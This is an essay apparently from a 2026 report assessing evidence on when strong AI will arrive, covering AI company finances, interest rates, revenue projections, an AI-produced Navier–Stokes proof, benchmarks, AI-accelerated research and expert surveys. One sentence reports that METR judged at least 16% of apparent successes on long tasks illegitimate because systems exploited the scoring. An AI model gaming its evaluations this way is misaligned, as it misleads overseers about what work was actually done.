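By Bayes' rule, commercial growth is evidence that strong AI is near only to the extent that such growth is more likely if strong AI is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone thinks growth like this would have a 90% chance of happening if strong AI were less than ten years off, and a 45% chance if it were much further away, because useful but limited systems could also produce it. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a person who began with a 10% probability of strong AI within ten years would move to 18%. To get a ratio of 10, they would have to think that limited systems had only a 9% chance of selling this well, which is hard to maintain after looking at what customers buy.

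### What the money buys

Commercial growth could bring strong AI nearer by funding research, whatever today's products can do. This argument holds only if companies spend the money on computing power and researchers, and if that spending brings enough progress to reach strong AI before the money runs out.

The money is certainly available for now. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches to 2045. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Some of this computing will be used to answer customers' requests rather than train new models, but research is also part of the plan. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it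 fails to do this.

Much of this spending depends on borrowing and on investors' patience. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The large technology companies are profitable, but they are close to the limit of what their own businesses can pay for. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, almost all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Bank of America estimates that such companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and end up about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's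 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Capital spending by the four companies has nearly tripled in two years. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of current world output. Growth will slow before then or soon after, unless AI itself has begun to make the world much richer.

Progress in AI seems to depend on the percentage growth in inputs rather than the number of dollars added. For example, if each equal step forward takes three times as much spending as the last, tripling spending every two years produces a step every two years. Once spending levels off, this source of progress stops, even though spending is higher than ever. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore consider strong AI more likely in the next several years, while spending is growing rapidly, but less likely in the years just after that if it has not arrived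 by then, because progress would be slower.

People can also choose to develop AI more slowly than their funding allows. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, two months before his company raised about $80 billion by selling shares.

I would still rate this as the best of the three arguments.

 The link from money to computing power is plain to see, and the doubt is only about how far more computing power leads.

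### What investors expect

The valuations of AI companies seem to reflect the expectations of people with money at stake, but they amount to a forecast of strong AI only if we assume that nothing less could justify them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. By Observer's count of the shares, that made the company worth about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 14 times its annualised revenue.

Two quite different sets of beliefs would justify Anthropic's valuation. In the first, investors see a 10% chance that Anthropic will have strong AI in five years, earn $1.2 trillion a year in profit, and be worth 15 times that, or $18 trillion. They think it will otherwise be worthless. Its expected value in five years is then $1.8 trillion, and investors who want a return of 10% a year would pay $1.1 trillion today.

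Now suppose the investors don't expect strong AI at all. They think that in five years Anthropic will have $300 billion in revenue, keep a quarter of it as profit, and be worth 25 times that profit, or about $1.9 trillion. At the same discount rate of 10% a year, they would pay just under $1.2 trillion for the company today. Both groups could buy the same shares at the same time for nearly the same price, so we cannot infer from the price which group is buying.

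Ordinary business results seem to matter a great deal to AI companies' valuations. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI's missed revenue target contributed to a fall in technology shares across Asia. If investors form their expectations largely from revenue, their valuations add little to the evidence that revenue already provides.

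### What interest rates can show

Interest rates are a better test of whether markets expect strong AI, because they reflect expectations about the whole economy and not about one company's share of it. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A standard formula in economics links it to growth:

r = d + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, d is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With d at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 11%.

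The reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer later, such as someone about to inherit a fortune, have less reason to save now. When everyone saves less and wants to borrow more, lenders can charge higher interest rates. Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect, since there is no point in saving for a future you don't expect to see.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They compared countries and found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the formula predicts. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades, or they were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make money by betting on higher rates.

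The formula has weak points. Strong AI might not bring growth of 10%, for example if people restrict its use or if physical work slows the rest of the economy. The gains might go to a few owners, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which would lower interest rates. And a trader who is right that strong AI will arrive in fifteen years could go broke before others agree.

A bigger problem is that a live possibility would barely affect interest rates. Take a bond that pays $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation. It is worth about $41 today at a real rate of 3%, but only about $4 at 11%. If investors saw a 10% chance that growth was about to jump to 10% and a 90% chance that it would stay at 2%, the formula implies a price equal to the weighted average, $37.50. That corresponds to a real rate of 3.3%, an increase well within the normal movements of the bond market. At a 50%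 chance, the rate would be about 5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely, but very weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

Rising interest rates also would not prove that strong AI is near. Bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026, but government deficits and fears of inflation can raise yields, and so can heavy borrowing by technology companies, even if their data centres never lead to strong AI.

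*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looks at how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, rather than at whether rates were high or low. If a release persuaded investors that explosive growth was nearer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds. In the paper's simple model, this means that investors either came to expect less growth or came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or an end to scarcity, were less likely.

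This finding counts against the idea that investors saw each new model as a step towards explosive growth. But yields respond to surprises, so they could fall when a good model was less impressive than investors had expected, even if investors still took strong AI seriously. Those two years also had only a few major releases, and a lot of other news moves the bond market over several weeks. The study ends before the commercial growth of 2025 and 2026.

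### How far the revenue trend reaches

One can also project revenue forward to the point where AI would have to be doing a large part of the world's work. World output is about $117 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that slightly over half of it goes to workers, so world labour income is roughly $60 trillion. Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, which would have to grow sixtyfold to equal a tenth of that income, or $6 trillion. If revenue tripled every year, it would get there in about 3.7 years (ln 60 / ln 3), in the spring of 2030.

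The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the growth rate stays constant. Tripling every year is a growth rate of 200%. The table shows what happens if that rate instead shrinks each year by a quarter (200%, 150%, 112.5%...) or by half (200%, 100%, 50%...).

| Years after July 2026 | Constant tripling | Rate shrinks by a quarter | Rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
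| 2 | $0.9 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 3 | $2.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 4 | $8.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 5 | $24 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 6 | $73 trillion | $7.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the rate shrinks by a quarter each year, revenue reaches $6 trillion after about 5.6 years, early in 2032. If it halves each year, revenue levels off near $1.4 trillion. All three paths are identical in the first year, so we won't be able to tell them apart from the mid-2027 figures. The constant rate cannot last long, since revenue would exceed all the wages in the world by the sixth year. Recent figures suggest that the rate is shrinking. If OpenAI's revenue was flat in October 2026, the two companies together grew by about 8% that month, a pace that would multiply their revenue by 2.6 over a year. One month is very little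 evidence, though, and Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again before the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027* and the November forecast by Lifland and his co-authors, uses revenue as an anchor for its timelines. An anchor is a quantity that we can measure today and whose value we can roughly guess for when strong AI exists, so the forecaster only has to estimate how long it will take to get from today's value to that one. Revenue suits this better than most test scores, which stop being informative once systems get nearly everything right. *AI 2027* also gave revenue figures for points along the way, so we can check how closely events are following its scenario. By Todd's account, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But he also reports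 that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so a forecaster who had used revenue alone would have put strong AI too early by the scenario's own measure.

The revenue benchmark for strong AI is also uncertain because nobody knows how much strong AI would cost to use. Revenue of $6 trillion would mean it was doing a tenth of the world's paid work if it cost as much as the workers it replaced, but all of that work if competition drove its price down to a tenth of their wages. A company might also use strong AI for its own research before selling it, so it could arrive while revenue was still far below the benchmark.

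## Research breakthroughs as evidence that strong AI is nearer

Revenue is only indirect evidence of what AI systems can do, since it depends on what customers choose to pay for. A proof or a test score is more direct because people outside the company can often examine what the system did, but it may still be weak evidence about when strong AI will arrive.

A breakthrough should shorten someone's timeline only if it was more likely to happen with strong AI near than with strong AI far off. Suppose someone gives strong AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then produces a result that this person would have given a 60% chance if strong AI were that close and a 20% chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the result had a 50% chance even with strong AI far off, the ratio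 would be only 1.2 and the probability would rise to about 23%, though the result might make the same headlines.

How surprising a result is doesn't determine how strongly it supports strong AI being near. If the result had a 3% chance of occurring with strong AI near and a 1% chance with strong AI far off, it favors the near timeline by a ratio of 3 to 1. If it had a 1% chance in both cases, it is very surprising but shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the timeline.

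A failure would also have been evidence. In the first example, the system had a 40% chance of failing if strong AI was near and an 80% chance if it was far off, so a failure would have halved the odds and cut the probability to 11%. Someone who would have ignored the failure should not be swayed by the success. In practice, failures are hard to count because companies rarely announce them. Suppose a company tries ten problems and has a 30% chance of solving each one if strong AI is near and a 10% chance if it is far off. Success on one problem that the company named in advance has a ratio of 3. But the chance of at least one success in ten is 97% if strong AI is near and 65% if it is far off, a ratio of only 1.5. A reader who learns that something worked, but not how many problems the company tried, should use the smaller ratio.

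### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest recent case comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can occur (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

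About 100 AI agents first spent some 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

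A Lean proof removes most of the risk of an error in the argument, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem the Clay Institute posed. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and the institute's rules require publication followed by two years of general acceptance. Todd wrote in October that validation could take several years, which may reflect this procedure as much as any doubt about the proof.

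The problem was also closer to being solved than its prize suggests. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had resolved a related problem. The rumour was true, though their problem concerned a version of the Euler equations. Martin Hairer, one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement criticising the AI companies, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Another signatory, James Maynard of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. A good mathematician can usually explain why a proof works, so solving the problem seems to fall short of doing everything a mathematician does.

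In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. Todd states that AI had by then solved hundreds more important open problems, but his source, The Economist, attributed that claim to OpenAI. A specialist can take months to referee one long paper, so specialists will need a long time to check the whole collection. Even a complete check would not show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

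### What the 2054 estimate adds

The December 2024 ESPAI gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", as Todd describes the question. Under that wording, other famous problems could count, and no prize would have to be awarded. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

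The same survey round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, so its respondents, taken as a group, expected machines to outdo people at every task twelve years before a machine solved one famous problem in mathematics. The two dates do not strictly conflict, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still need twelve years for a problem none of them has solved. A machine has now solved the problem and HLMI has not arrived, which shows that the solution did not require HLMI. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that HLMI must be close because the supposedly harder task has been done.

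A sceptic can take that lesson too far by deciding after every success that the task never needed general intelligence, so that no result ever counts as evidence. To avoid this, people should use the probabilities they would have given before the event. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted a result of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Anyone who agreed with Marcus thought the result was very unlikely if strong AI was far off. They should now either change their timeline a good deal or explain why the result would have been almost as unlikely if strong AI was near.

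A moderate likelihood ratio seems reasonable. Computers can check proofs, so developers can train a system on enormous numbers of attempts without a person marking each one. Computers can also check who won a chess game, and the program that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. But the recent results in mathematics come from large language models, the same kind of system that writes software and drafts letters. Someone might have given the proof a 30% chance of appearing by now if strong AI were less than ten years away, and a 15% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, which would raise a 20% probability of strong AI within ten years to 33%.

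### Tests that systems outgrow

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be hard to pass with specialised skill. The test places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

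Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score used the foundation's standard harness, while the 99.9% score used features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model can keep in view at one time. Such features are fair in a test of what a complete system can do. But comparing 99.9% with July's 30.2% would mix the effect of better models with the effect of a different harness, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

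If we accept the higher score, a system that most specialists would not call strong AI can get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3. The next perfect score will then be about as likely whether strong AI is near or far off, so its likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

METR tried to postpone this problem by measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives it a 50% chance of success. In METR's January 2026 figures, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks. The trend could have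 sped up or slowed down since then without this measure showing it.

The measure is easy to misread even within its range. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed the widespread view that the trend confirmed AGI within five years. One reason for caution is that a 50% success rate is too low for most work. METR put the public frontier in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also found that the ratio between the two stays roughly constant as models improve. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had managed 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

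We can extend that curve to estimate the task length at 99% success. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so raising the odds fourfold shortened the task by a factor of 8. On the type of curve that METR fits, each further fourfold rise shortens it by another factor of 8. Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which takes a little over three such steps from 50%, and the task length falls from 12 hours to about 44 seconds. Nobody has measured that end of the curve well, so the figure is only an illustration. If horizons double every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated, systems would go from 50% to 99% success on 12-hour tasks in a little over three years.

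Metavert also reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because systems had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

### The first-step fallacy

People who extend these trends to strong AI assume that longer tasks and higher scores are steps toward it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the early 1950s, came to doubt the same assumption about his own field. In 1960 he discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all the everyday knowledge that such sentences require, so he did not take success with easier sentences as a sign that fully automatic, high-quality translation was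 coming.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy and applied the idea to AI as a whole. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that early success doesn't justify predicting final success, since a person who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart compared AI researchers to someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

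The monkey would have climbed the tree whether or not a moon landing was near, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The fallacy is an error of inference, and the approach itself may or may not eventually succeed. Bar-Hillel was right about the translation programs of his day, and American funding for the field collapsed later in the 1960s. Yet present systems can translate his sentence correctly, because developers largely gave up on writing the rules by hand and trained systems on huge amounts of text.

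The best reply to Dreyfus is that AI systems have become more general. His targets were mostly programs that did one thing, like the expert systems of the 1980s, whereas one model can now attempt research mathematics and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A system that widens its range gets closer to strong AI by definition. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. He also warns that it is unclear how strongly success in mathematics and programming supports the idea that an AI could build a much more capable successor on its own.

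The reply's weak point is that researchers can most easily measure progress on tasks that someone can state clearly and check. A system could become good at a very wide range of such tasks and remain poor at others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), examined work that is harder to state and check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

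Dreyfus could point out that the agents completed every engineering step and still did not produce research that the experts would accept. A defender of the reply could answer that agents of a few years earlier would have failed at the engineering, so the main difficulty is now judging the work rather than doing it. Two rejections don't decide between these views. They would happen a quarter of the time to a capable human newcomer who satisfied such authors half the time, and they would be certain if the agents had no chance of satisfying them. The rejections therefore give a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the view that the agents of mid-2026 could not do this work, but they are much weaker evidence about the agents of 2028. The authors may also have judged the agents against their own way of answering the question.

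### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress in automating AI research is a sign that strong AI is getting nearer, and it can also bring it nearer. Outsiders can try such automation on a small scale. Conitzer gave a publicly available system one prompt asking it to train a language model from scratch, with no detail on how to proceed. The system did so without further help, though the new model was far weaker than the one that built it.

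The companies have published measurements on a larger scale. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success was very uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

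AI agents' work at OpenAI has grown much faster than measured capabilities. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, puts that work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. On OpenAI's internal version of an index that combines many test scores, capabilities have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, estimates 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two series differ in method and period, but taken at face value they imply a pace only 17% faster. The extra agent work may not have affected the scores yet, because a model released in the autumn draws on research from months before.

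Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected such figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* and found that decision-making was the least automated part of the work. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to take costly or risky steps.

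The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which Lifland and his co-authors used in their forecast. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap for going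 faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Because of these redactions, readers must take METR's word for much of what they could otherwise have checked directly, and they have to decide how far they trust it. There are reasons to give its judgement weight. It accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier assessment of research automation as inadequately supported. Its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also gave reasons for doubt, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that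 are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

A few days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement.

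### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' labour about ten times. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so three times the output needs nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further.

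Anthropic's staff told METR that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls. Also, if it takes ten times the labour to double the pace of progress, most of the productivity gain from automation does not translate into faster improvement in models.

Whether AI progress feeds on itself depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research, compared with how much more research the next generation takes. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next takes twice as much research to build. If one generation took 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that 21, unless people add more compute or staff. If each generation instead makes research 2.5 times as fast, the intervals shrink to 9.6 months and then 7.7. In September 2026,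 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, as in the first case.

METR's later finding is consistent with this. Anthropic was still adding compute, which can speed up a company's progress even if the feedback would fade without it. But the finding makes the second case more plausible than it was in September. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That extrapolation requires the gains from each new model to keep exceeding the growing difficulty of research.

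Even without a runaway process, a lasting doubling of pace would fit twenty years of progress into ten. Someone who, at the old pace, gave strong AI a 20% chance within ten years and a 40% chance within twenty would now give it 40% within ten. This assumes that the doubling lasts and applies to everything strong AI needs, but METR measured it at one company and on well-specified tasks. If that person gives the assumption an even chance of being true, and expects the old pace to continue otherwise, the probability is 30%.

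## What surveys of experts have found

Few people can judge for themselves whether a speed-up at one company will last, or how much a proof about fluids reveals about strong AI, but they can ask what people who work on AI expect. The press mostly quotes company leaders and a few famous researchers, who may not be typical. A survey asks many people the same question, so it shows how common a view is among them. Repeating the survey can show whether that view has changed.

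### The first surveys

Donald Michie, who led early research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, ran a survey in 1972 and reported it the next year in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all of them said 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, in roughly equal numbers. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but this is only a rough figure because the answers were such round numbers.

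For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 answered. The median date for a 50% chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group of respondents, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075.

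The groups were very different. The largest was 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford, and their median date was 2040. The median for 29 people from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors was 2050. The rest were members of the Greek AI society and people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI. People who travel to an AGI conference probably take the idea more seriously than most computer scientists do, and they made up over 40% of the sample. A different mix of groups would have given a different overall date.

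### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

ESPAI avoids this problem by choosing people according to a fixed rule. AI Impacts, the research project that runs it, looks up everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year and emails each of them. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. People who publish at these venues do AI research that other specialists respect, but they are not necessarily good at forecasting.

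According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to take part. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. Before the survey began, it had test respondents explain aloud how they understood each question.

AI Impacts gives each respondent only part of the survey, sending each question to a random 5% to 50% of them. This lets it ask more questions and try different versions of the same one. For example, some people get a list of years and give the chance of HLMI by each, while others get a list of probabilities and give the year for each. Some are asked about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. Since the assignment is random, a large difference between two groups' answers must come mostly from the questions rather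 than the people.

The 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Respondents from Asia expected it in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a related survey in late 2019, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Their 296 respondents had also published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the aggregate date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. But the survey used a less demanding definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI definition covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper. If respondents had paid close attention to the definition and their outlook had not changed since 2016, they should have given an earlier date. AI Impacts'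 *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats the 2019 survey as separate from its own series because of such changes in wording.

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. The 738 respondents put the 50% date at 2059, a change of only two years from the earlier result.

The date then moved about twelve years earlier in one round, from 2059 to 2047. AI Impacts sent out the 2023 survey in October, fourteen months after the previous one by its own count. Later calculations put the 2022 date at 2060, which makes the change thirteen years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and many researchers had probably just seen a machine do things they expected much later. The four extra venues may explain part of the change, since they widened the range of researchers surveyed, but they can't explain why the date moved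 again, to 2042, in December 2024, when the survey used the same six venues.

The 50% date for full automation of labour also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. It is still more than half a century later than the HLMI date, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why.

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts describes the 2024 round on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

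Portfolio suggests that the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their employees may give earlier dates because they can see unreleased systems. They also have financial and social reasons to believe in their employers' plans. If AI Impacts had reached more of them, the date would probably have been earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

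### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

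The panel asked whether one particular route would work, not when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 15% chance of producing AGI within twenty years, and some new method a 40% chance in the same period. If the two are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%. This respondent would be among the 76% but still gives AGI a 49% chance within twenty years.

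It is also unclear what counts as scaling up current approaches. In late 2024 companies began to train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the new models were much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers might disagree about whether this was a new approach or more of the same. If AGI arrives after ten changes of that size, both the 76% and the remaining 24% could claim to have been right.

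The finding still has some bearing on timelines. AI companies are spending most of their money on larger versions of their current systems, and some forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that this will be enough. Three quarters of the respondents disagree, which should worry anyone with such a forecast.

### The LEAP panel

The most recent of the main surveys is the LEAP wave that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Unlike ESPAI, which recruits a new sample each time, LEAP returns to the same people, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. As of late 2025, the panel had about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only some of the experts build AI, and more than half worked on AI policy (119) or were economists (68).

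The superforecasters and the experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming that it does, the superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 and the experts gave 2050.

The institute asked the panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI existed, rather than when AGI would exist. This question can be settled clearly, but a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 if they think their colleagues won't acknowledge it until then. Such questions are easy to misreport. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of an earlier question of this type, because readers pointed out that a forecast of what panellists will say is not the probability that something will happen.

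The LEAP experts gave a later date than the ESPAI respondents, which is odd, because HLMI includes physical work and has a tighter limit on cost. A world with HLMI would almost certainly also have AGI in LEAP's sense, so a consistent respondent should date AGI no later than HLMI. The LEAP experts also answered sixteen months later, after much further progress. Either the two groups hold different views or the form of the questions had a large effect. Either way, neither 2042 nor 2050 represents what "the experts" think.

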